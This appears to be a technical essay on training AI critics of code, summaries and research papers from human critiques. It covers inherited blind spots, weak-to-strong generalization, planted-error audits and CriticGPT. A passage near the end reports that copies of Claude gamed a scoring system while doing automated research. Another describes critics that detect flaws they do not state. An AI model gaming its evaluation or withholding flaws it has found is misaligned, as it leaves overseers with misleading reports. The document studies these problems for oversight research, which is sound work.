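| 60% | 69% | 100% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 16% | 0% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0% | 34% | 64% |

At temperature 0.5, the critic mentions the common type more often than the reviewers did and almost never mentions the rare one. The reviewers mentioned the common type 12 times as often as the rare type, while the critic mentions it about 250 times as often. This temperature removes random misses, but it also worsens the blind spot for the rare type.

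Low temperature suppresses comments that fewer than half of reviewers would make, and most real errors may fall below that threshold. In the BMJ trials, reviewers caught about 30% of major errors on average, so a critic that imitated them perfectly would probably catch fewer errors at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

Differences in wording can make this worse. Suppose 60% of reviewers mention a flaw, but they open their comments in 20 different ways, each with a 3% probability. The other 40% all write "No issues". At temperature 0.5, the critic writes "No issues" about 90% of the time because that is the most common opening. A developer can reduce the effect by giving all critiques a standard format, such as starting with the error type.

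Low temperature also helps by suppressing mistaken objections that only a few reviewers would raise. The formula treats a rare correct comment and a rare false alarm the same way.

### Sampling many critiques

Repeated sampling at temperature 1 instead makes rarely mentioned flaws more likely to appear. As with a panel of independent reviewers, the chance that a flaw with mention rate *p* appears at least once in *n* critiques is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a flaw with a 5% mention rate, the chance is 34% with 8 critiques, 64% with 20, and just over 90% with 45. At temperature 0.5, 20 critiques would give only about a 5% chance.

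False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a critic could raise ten unfounded objections to a program, each with a 5% probability per critique, 20 critiques will contain about six of the ten. Someone or something must then recognise the valid comment among them. Keeping only the comments that appear in most of the critiques would be another majority vote and would again discard the rare type.

The 5% average can also hide a deeper blind spot, as average recall can for human reviewers. If the critic mentions the same 10% of the rare flaws half the time and never mentions the other 90%, it still averages 5%, but 20 critiques will reveal only about 10% of the flaws.

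### Specialists who write about what they know

A vote gives the wrong answer when most people share a mistake, but a model can still learn the right one from the few who know it if they supply most of the data on that subject. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about an invented world.

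They began with experts whose mistakes were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. They then gave each expert particular areas of knowledge and varied how closely the experts kept to them. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts *a* and *b*, the condition for beating both is

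E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well an expert answers a question and g is the share of the training answers to that question that come from that expert. In other words, whoever knows more about a subject must also write more about it.

Critiques satisfy this condition less easily than the simulated paragraphs did. Each test question covered one fact, and an expert who had never written about that fact didn't affect the answer. But a code reviewer who knows nothing about permission checks still affects what the critic learns, because training treats the reviewer's silence as a sign that the code is sound.

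Suppose one reviewer in ten is a security specialist who reports a missing permission check 90% of the time, while the others never report it. If all of them review the same kinds of code equally often, the critic will mention the flaw 9% of the time at temperature 1 and 1% at temperature 0.5. If specialists write 80% of the reviews of security-sensitive files, the figures for those files become 72% and 87%. A developer could also ask about each error type separately and collect answers only from people qualified to judge it, so that other reviewers' silence wouldn't count.

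A model may even combine what different people know. Abreu and colleagues asked a somewhat larger model questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts known to different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a baseline that guessed from word associations. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. A critic might similarly catch a fault that spans two modules reviewed by different people, especially if it reasons in writing before it comments.

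### Habits that models have learned from annotators

Research on annotation bias gives a way to check whether models absorb the habits of the people who produce their training data. Most of this research concerns short language tasks and models far smaller than today's critic models.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied the SNLI dataset in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To build SNLI, its makers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. Classifying a worker's sentence should require comparing it with the original, but a simple word-counting classifier that saw only the workers' sentences labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 52%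 to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

The classifier succeeded because workers took shortcuts. They often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never", and made one uncertain by adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose example of a true sentence described dogs in a field as animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" became telltale signs of a true sentence in the data.

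More capable models had learned the shortcuts too. The best of three was right 93% of the time on sentences that the simple classifier had labelled correctly and 73% of the time on the rest. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the model had also learned a good deal of the real task.

Models also learn to recognise individual writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested BERT, an early language model, on three datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, BERT could identify the five most productive annotators from their questions alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Giving BERT the identity of each question's writer raised its accuracy on all three datasets by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been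 due to chance.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The new annotators might have written harder questions, so the researchers took the most productive annotators and moved some of each one's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had been unfamiliar with the writer. On MultiNLI, the largest dataset, the change was marginal.

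The number of contributors may explain the difference. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24% of the dataset. MultiNLI had 380 writers and more than 400,000 examples. A critic trained on critiques from a handful of prolific reviewers will probably learn those particular reviewers' habits.

Instructions can give all of a dataset's annotators the same habit. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for repeated phrases in the examples shown to annotators for 14 datasets. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples followed one pattern, such as starting with "How long", and so did 61% of the data that annotators then wrote. In two datasets where the researchers could compare instructions with and without examples, the pattern was much less common when the instructions had no examples.

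Models trained only on data that followed the pattern did worse on test questions that didn't. Across the six datasets used to test two sizes of the T5 model, the smaller model's average score fell from 52.6 on questions that followed the pattern to 44.0 on the others, a drop of 16%. The larger model's fell from 54.5 to 50.0, or 8%. For critics, this suggests that guidelines whose only examples are crashes will produce reviewers who write about crashes, and then a critic that does the same. The larger model's smaller drop also suggests that more capable models copy less.

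Replacing the human writers with language models doesn't necessarily remove such habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had language models write SNLI-style data, and a classifier could again guess many labels from one sentence alone. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models may share some habits.

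Researchers have also found it hard to train these habits away. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to training examples that a classifier can solve from one sentence alone. Removing this correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. But SNLI's test sentences contain the same shortcuts, so a model that stops using them gains little on that test even if it has improved at the task itself.

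Unlike these studies, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) changed only the labels, for the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence. Standard systems had stayed at 79% to 83% accuracy for a decade. The researchers had a leading language model relabel the human-labelled training text, then retrained three of these systems on it. Accuracy rose by several percentage points on test sets that the relabelling had not touched. The human labels had limited the systems' accuracy, at least in part.

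### What the model knew beforehand

The systems in the annotation studies learned their task mostly from their annotators. A modern critic starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of code, security advice and statistics, so it may recognise flaws that its reviewers don't. A few critiques might be enough to show it what the task is, and it could then apply its own knowledge.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea with models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels and measured

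performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model after training on correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did it no harm.

The students, all from the GPT-4 family, nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks they recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles they recovered anywhere from almost none of it to over 40%. On predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. That last task is probably the closest to a critic's work, since it involves judging open-ended text.

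These figures give a rough idea of how far prior knowledge could shrink an inherited blind spot. Suppose reviewers catch 5% of a certain error type, and a critic trained on complete critiques would catch 80%. After training on the reviewers' critiques, a critic that recovers half the gap would catch 42.5%, and one that recovers a tenth would catch 12.5%. But the experiments measured overall accuracy, and the share recovered could be much lower for errors that a supervisor misses most consistently.

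Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) later measured directly what happens where the supervisor is wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, they trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the same tasks and looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student could answer after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels instead answered 72% of these questions correctly and got the other 28% wrong.

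Students gained less when they and their supervisors already made similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between them. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, but they did not compare those models with people. If critics' mistakes also come to resemble those of human reviewers, the critics' own knowledge will make up for fewer of the reviewers' blind spots.

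In some tasks, a model does better without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one where five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels that were only 60% accurate. A model that used no human labels reached 80%, the same accuracy as with correct labels. The method failed when the researchers chose a standard that the model had no way to infer, which was that the better poem is the one that mentions the sun. A critic might likewise recognize a common security flaw without being told about it, but it can't apply a team's private naming rules until someone supplies them.

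### Getting a student to trust its own knowledge

Training can encourage a student to disagree with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not help on every dataset.

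Stopping training early can also help. When students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, apparently because they learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks and about 5 on chatbot answers. Finding that moment requires some correct labels, which a set of planted errors could provide for a critic.

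In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger improvement. Two of its researchers spent a week on methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The copies could submit their methods for scoring while they worked, and they sometimes gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not expected. The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the resulting method on a production model. Near-perfect recovery is therefore possible in at least one setting, but a developer can't yet count on it for a new critic.

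### Which mistakes a student copies

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students with very different accuracy. Burns and colleagues showed this with science questions, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal representation of each question. When the supervisor's mistakes were random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than the labels it learned from. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and was barely more accurate than the supervisor.

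They also combined random and systematic errors by adding random mistakes to the labels of a predictable supervisor. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the added mistakes. It had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic errors, much as the temperature calculation predicts for random misses and blind spots.

An extreme version added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% on the original tasks to about 5%.

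Critics may be closer to this extreme than the students in the main experiments were. A language model has been trained on many human reviews and can probably predict what a reviewer would say and leave out. The students had no such training in imitating small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human supervision.

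More data from the same reviewers may not help, because a student that perfectly fits unlimited labels would still copy every systematic mistake in them. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly reports that, in recent theory, students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct these.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a supervisor that learns from data in which some group is rare, such as cows photographed away from pastures, and then labels data in which that group has a different share. If the two shares are equal, a student trained on those labels beats the supervisor once it has enough of them. If the shares differ, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it may not beat the supervisor even with unlimited labels. The same problem may arise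 when reviewers who learned on ordinary code label a collection full of concurrent programs.

Liu and colleagues improved the student's results by retraining it on the examples where it was most confident. This worked across ten pairs of models on image benchmarks and other tests, but it relies on confidence being a reasonable guide to the truth. If a critic were confident in its judgments but consistently failed to report a certain flaw, retraining would only reinforce that failure.

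*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) derives a more general rule for simple linear models. A student copies the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. A developer who picks reviewers by overall accuracy may therefore choose the wrong ones. If the rule carries over to language models, they would be especially prone to copying human blind spots, because a model trained on so much human writing can represent them well.

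Li and Cai also show formally why comparing reviewers with one another can't expose a mistake they all share. They write each supervisor's label as *f* + *e*, the truth plus an error. If the truth were *f* + *h* instead, and each supervisor's error were *e* − *h*, all the labels would be the same. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs some examples with known answers. The developer may need only a few, because choosing how much to trust each of five supervisors involves at most four unknown quantities, however large the student is. Planted errors can provide such examples if whoever plants them can think of flaws the reviewers would miss.

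## Training a critic on human-written critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI built a critic of summaries, an early and well-documented case of imitation training. Its models are long out of date, but anyone who trains a critic on human critiques still faces the same choices.

### How OpenAI trained a critic of summaries

Each task began with a text, such as a short story or news article, and a question about one aspect of it. The answer was a summary of up to a paragraph. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the model's answer described a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

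The researchers collected their data in three rounds:

1. Labellers (paid contractors) wrote questions and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a model to answer such questions.
2. Labellers critiqued the model's answers, naming one flaw per critique, and the researchers trained a new model to write both answers and critiques.
3. Labellers read 8 to 16 of the new model's critiques of an answer and marked which were valid and helpful. The researchers then trained the final model on everything they had collected.

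The final training set for these summaries contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of helpfulness. The model learned from the judgements to predict which critiques people would find helpful, so that it could rank its own.

The model also learned to say whether an answer had any flaws. The researchers didn't collect separate labels for this, but counted an answer as flawless if a labeller wrote no critique of it. When a labeller missed the flaws in an answer, the model was therefore trained to say it had none. In the third round, labellers could add a better critique of their own, but only if they noticed something the model had not.

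Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way is "unlikely to output critiques that no human labeler would have written themselves".

### How the critic helped the people it learned from

To test the critic, the researchers asked labellers to write answers with a hidden flaw and record it. Other labellers, who had not seen the text before, then listed every flaw they could find. Those working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found it 45% of the time, although the model had learned from the same pool of labellers.

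A critic can help the labellers who wrote its training critiques because it learns from all of them, while each labeller works alone. If two labellers each have an independent 27% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 47% of the time (1 − 0.73²). The critic therefore helped about as much as a second labeller would have, and it could have done so without finding any flaws that the labellers as a group would miss.

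It also helped that the researchers sampled one critique at each of eight temperatures, from 0 to 1, because this gave rarer criticisms more chances to appear, as in the repeated-sampling calculation above. In an earlier trial, labellers found an average of 0.74 flaws per answer without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

Recognising a flaw is also easier than finding one. The texts ran to a few thousand words, and the labellers had instructions to read only as much as they needed, so some probably never reached the passage that exposed the flaw. With a critique, they knew what to look for and could check that one point.

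The 45% is the recall of a person working with a critic, since people still decided which critiques were valid. If the critic had worked alone, nobody would have discarded its mistakes. The assisted labellers seem to have been about as careful as the unassisted ones, since the people who wrote the flawed answers accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers and 73% of those from unassisted labellers.

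The test also could not reveal a blind spot that all the labellers shared, because labellers had invented the hidden flaws and so at least one of them could think of each flaw. The experiment is good evidence that imitation training can produce a critic that reduces random misses, but it does not show whether such a critic would catch errors that none of the labellers would notice.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

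A model may be able to tell that an answer is probably flawed and still fail to name the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used a person's judgment of how valid and serious the model's critique of each answer was. If the estimates pick better answers than the critiques do, the critiques are leaving out some of what the model can detect.

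On summaries, the estimate picked better answers than the critiques did, by about the same margin for large and small models. The same was true of a type of logic puzzle. The critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension, but on those tasks a program with the correct answers checked each critique, so the model could benefit from a lucky guess.

Another test paired honest answers with deliberately misleading ones. The model, rather than a person, scored how helpful its critiques were, and the researchers treated the answer with the higher-scoring critique as the misleading one. Sampling more critiques made this method more accurate, but it was never as accurate as the model's direct estimate.

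A developer may learn more by asking a critic whether a passage is sound than by relying on the flaws it points out unprompted. However, its judgment doesn't always rest on a specific flaw. A model may rate an answer poorly because the style resembles that of careless writers, in which case there is no unstated criticism behind the low rating. The model also learns to treat answers as flawless when labellers found nothing to criticise. If they all overlooked a type of error, the model's judgment and its critiques will agree, but both will be wrong.

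### Code review comments as training data

OpenAI paid people to write critiques for training its model. Developers of code critics usually collect comments that programmers have already written to one another, which cost much less but weren't written for that purpose.

Centellas-Claros and colleagues judged 48% of a sample from the dataset unsuitable. The dataset has 117,739 training pairs, each a code change and a comment, so at that rate about 56,000 of them would be unsuitable.

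The researchers also asked two language models to separate the suitable pairs from the rest. In one of the better attempts, GPT-3.5-turbo was given written criteria and kept 167 of the 383 pairs. About 119 of those were suitable and 48 were not, and it discarded another 80 suitable pairs. In one setup, GPT-4o-mini rejected 354 pairs. Describing the types of unsuitable comment in the prompt made little difference. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

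Even an accurate filter can make a blind spot worse. It would delete comments that depend on information outside the code shown, and these may be the only comments in the dataset about faults that span several files. A developer can instead keep these comments and add the missing files to the critic's input, so that the critic has a chance to learn from them.

### What cleaning can't restore

Rewriting keeps more of the data than filtering does. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) started with 176,613 comments from the same source as the dataset above. They removed 5,895 as irrelevant and had Llama-3.1-70B rewrite the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite without changing the message. One reviewer's comment that a function "doesn't do shit" became a recommendation to use a different function, with an explanation that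 the first one did not delete the list's elements.

The researchers then trained one model on 15,000 original comments and another on the rewritten versions, and compared each model's output with held-out comments of the same kind. They used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a generated text also appear in a reference text. The model trained on original comments scored 7.71, and the one trained on rewritten comments scored 11.26. Part of that gain may come from the more uniform wording of the rewritten comments, which makes them easier to predict.

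Rewriting can also change the meaning of a reviewer's comment. In another example, a reviewer asked whether an invalid ID should be −1 or 0. The rewritten comment recommended 0, an opinion the reviewer had not expressed.

Cleaning improves the wording of the comments but leaves their subjects mostly unchanged, so a comment about structure doesn't become one about a missing test. Llama classified 80% of the original comments as restructuring code, 19% as fixing bugs and 2.4% as testing (a comment could fall into more than one category).

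Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 code changes that lack a permission check. Reviewers mentioned the missing check in 50 of them and commented on something else in the other 950. Rewriting those 50 comments can improve their quality, but even if the rewriting is perfect, a critic that imitates the data will still mention the problem only 5% of the time. If a filter also removes 25 of the 50 comments because they refer to code in another file, the rate falls to 2.6% (25 of 975).

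Restoring the missing comments requires reviewing the code again, as models and engineers did for *AACR-Bench*. Ben Sghaier and colleagues had Llama write what it considered the ideal comment on each change before rating the human comment, but they used Llama's comments only as a standard for the ratings. Adding them to the dataset could have filled some gaps, although it would also have brought in Llama's mistakes and blind spots.

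Strict standards would leave very little human data to train on. *DeepCRCEval* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 comments from each of two widely used datasets for quality, subject, tone and whether the code shown was enough to support them. Only 3% of one sample and 8% of the other met all four criteria, and many of those dealt with typos or simple syntax errors. One of the paper's nine measures of quality was completeness, or whether a comment covered all the issues in the code. This measure comes closest to detecting blind spots, but it relies on the scorers noticing what the reviewer missed.

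Lu and colleagues also tested critics on code with known problems. One program had two methods that locked the same two resources in opposite orders, so each could wait for the other forever. Critics built from open-source review comments missed this. One generated a question about why the code was needed, and another generated an objection to a print statement. GPT-4, prompted with a list of criteria and three example reviews, identified the deadlock and explained how to prevent it. But GPT-4 was also far more capable than the other models, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the review comments contributed to their failure.

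### Models trained on conference reviews

Machine learning conferences publish many of their reviews, and developers have used them to train critics of research papers. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) started with 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. They kept about 79,000 reviews whose reviewers reported high confidence, and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to write similar reviews. A reviewer's confidence doesn't measure how many errors that reviewer catches, so this filter may have done little to remove blind spots. They also left out the papers' appendices, so the model could not learn to check proofs or details that appear only there.

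In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the human reviews before training on them. For each of 13,378 ICLR papers, language models combined the reviews, used the authors' replies to turn criticisms into suggestions, and looked for evidence in the paper to support each comment. Another step was a literature search to judge how new the work was, which could add points no reviewer had raised. The researchers then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the results.

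Combining reviews can fill some of the gaps in the training data, because a merged review can include a flaw that only one reviewer mentioned. As with a panel of reviewers, this helps much less with shared blind spots. A flaw that no reviewer mentions will be missing from the merged review too, and checking the existing comments against the paper won't add it.

Both models learned to rate papers much as people do. On a scale of 1 to 10, Idahl and Ahmadi's model and human reviewers both gave an average rating of 5.4, while its base model without the extra training averaged 8.1. Zhu and colleagues' model differed from the human rating by about 0.9 points on average. A critic that rates less generously is useful to authors, but its ratings don't show which flaws it found.

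### How similarity scores reward omissions

Idahl and Ahmadi also asked GPT-4o which of two generated reviews agreed better with the human reviews of a paper. Their model's reviews won 60% of comparisons with GPT-4o's own reviews, and a higher share against those of weaker models. They acknowledge that this method treats similarity to human reviews as a measure of quality, which may not always be right.

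Suppose a paper has ten errors and the human reviewer points out three. Critic A points out the same three, while Critic B points out two of those and five of the others.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, scored against the human review | 100% | 67% |
| Precision, scored against the human review | 100% | 29% |
| Recall, scored against all ten errors | 30% | 70% |
| Precision, scored against all ten errors | 100% | 100% |

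Critic B finds more than twice as many errors but scores much lower, because the test counts its five additional discoveries as false alarms. A developer who chose between the two critics by this score would keep the one with the human reviewer's blind spots.

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of automated reviewing by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that such scores depend on the quality and coverage of the human reviews. Comparing a critic with several human reviews of the same paper reduces the problem for random misses, since one reviewer may name what another overlooked, but it does not help with errors that all of them miss.

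Scores based on wording are also unreliable because two comments can describe the same bug in different words, and the same comment, such as "remove this line", can be good advice in one place and nonsense in another. A model that has not understood the code can still score well by making short, common remarks, since these often resemble something a reviewer wrote.

### What planted errors reveal

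Planted errors avoid these problems. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included altered numbers and equations, misreported findings from cited papers, and contradictions. Idahl and Ahmadi's model caught 2 of 177 errors in the astrophysics papers and 3 of 180 in the machine learning papers, the field it had trained on. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% and 81%, respectively.

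Human omissions may account for part of that failure, since conference reviewers probably don't often recalculate percentages or look up citations. But the reviewer model is also much smaller than GPT-5.5, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not test the same base model without the review training. They also gave the reviewer model only the first 15 pages of each paper, although half of the machine learning papers had nine pages or fewer.

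The same experiment suggests that a model can overlook errors because it is writing the way a referee would. When asked in one sentence to write a report "as if you were a journal referee", Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the errors in the machine learning papers. With long instructions that covered checking mathematics, numbers and citations, it caught 51%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 44% to 72%. Both models could find many errors that they did not report in an ordinary review. The detailed instructions also raised the share of false alarms on these papers for all three models that the researchers tested this way.

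Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, controlled for model size by training four reviewers from the same 8-billion-parameter model, using the same set of ICLR papers and reviews. They tested the reviewers on 115 papers with one planted logical error in each. For comparison, they tested a much larger model with no special training for reviewing. Rating agreement in the table is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model's ratings match the human average exactly.

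| Reviewer | Method | Rating agreement | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | Imitation | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | Imitation | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, 397 billion parameters | Instructions only | 0.83 | 21% |

CycleReviewer and AI-Scientist-v2 agreed with human ratings about equally well, but one caught ten times as many errors as the other. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed that difference. The table also shows that small size alone can't explain the low recall of the two models trained by imitation, because ProReviewer is just as small and has higher recall.

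However, the four small models differed in more than reinforcement learning. ProReviewer first imitated a 397-billion-parameter model that read each paper section by section and kept a log of claims and open questions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for detailed, well-supported reviews, among other things. Its advantage could come from the better teacher, the log or the rewards. ProReviewer still missed 73% of the errors. It had recorded some of these in its log but left them out of the final review, much like the summary critics that detected flaws without stating them.

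### Changing only the reviewers

None of these comparisons varies only the reviewers, so none can isolate how much of a critic's blind spot comes from them. A researcher could measure this by collecting two sets of critiques of the same programs, one from ordinary reviewers and one from reviewers also told to look for security flaws. Such an instruction worked well in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, so the two sets should differ most on those flaws.

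The researcher would then train two copies of one model, using the same number of critiques, format and settings, and test both on planted errors of several types. Testing an untrained copy would show which errors the model could already find. Suppose reviewers mention a missing input check 5% of the time without the instruction and 40% with it. If the two critics then catch it 20% and 50% of the time, a 35-point difference between the reviewers has produced a 30-point difference between the critics. If both catch it 50% of the time, the model's earlier knowledge has made up for what the reviewers left out.

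## Training a critic on human ratings of its critiques

Recognising a valid criticism is easier than thinking of it, so reviewers may give a high rating to a critique that identifies a flaw they would never have mentioned. Reinforcement learning from these ratings can therefore produce a critic that makes criticisms its reviewers would not have made. The best-documented example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from GPT-4 in 2024. Its developers reported that training had also taught it to leave out certain types of error, so it is useful for studying blind spots. It is otherwise mainly of historical interest now. Trębacz and colleagues say that it was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use, unlike their later reviewer.

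### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT reviewed code, mostly Python, that ChatGPT had written in answer to users' questions. McAleese and colleagues trained it in five steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to plant subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. A critic model wrote several critiques of each edited answer.
3. The contractor who had planted the bugs compared three of these critiques with a fourth made from their own bug descriptions. They scored each one from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or made-up problems. They also scored its overall quality.
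4. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors tested their bugs on an existing critic and were supposed to keep only those it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated the critic twice while collecting data, so later contractors tested their bugs against a stronger model.

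When the finished critic reviews new code, a search helps it write a longer critique. The search makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends those two in the same way, for four rounds in total. The first round produces 4 critiques and each later round produces 8, for a total of 28. From these, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

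reward model score + *b* × number of quoted passages,

where *b* is a length bonus that the developers set. A larger bonus produces critiques that catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. At the standard setting, a critique commented on about four passages.

### Why planted bugs make ratings more reliable

Raters have to find the flaws in ordinary code themselves to judge whether a critique missed any. If they already know about a planted bug, they only need to check whether the critique names it. Suppose a critique overlooks a security hole that 10% of raters would notice on their own. The other 90% would have no reason to lower their rating for the omission, unless a contractor had planted the hole and they had seen a description of the bug.

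McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more about whether a critique named a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code came straight from ChatGPT's training data, and agreed more when the code contained a planted bug with a description.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, according to an automatic evaluation by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produced a poorer reward model. But planting bugs did not remove every bias, since contractors typically gave their own critiques higher scores than independent raters did.

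### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT and ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs. Contractors who all lack the same knowledge will share a blind spot, while misses caused by short reviews may be random.

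The researchers also tested the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself. Contractors, who did not know where each critique came from, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in the same share. But this test used only answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem, so it could not show whether CriticGPT catches errors that all the raters would miss.

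Another experiment came closer to testing that. The researchers ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% as similarly poor.

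The two percentages have different denominators, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of all answers, contractors would have confirmed problems in 6% of all answers, the same share that second raters found on their own. Some contractors may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded convincing. The experiment shows that a critic can direct people to errors that a previous rater missed, but the rater may have missed those errors by chance.

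In another test, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's, but more than people produced alone. Since people mostly chose among the critic's comments, they probably did more to remove its false alarms than to catch problems it had missed. OpenAI also reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the model had invented.

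CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but still far more than people did. In its review of the `/safedir` function, it correctly flagged the insecure path check, but it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which was all the task required. Some of its comments on an encryption program were also wrong.

In a test of an early version, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to identify the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was an imbalance in computing power, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. This version also lacked the search. The result is a reason not to rely on preferences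 alone, since a critique that raters like may not help them reach the right answer.

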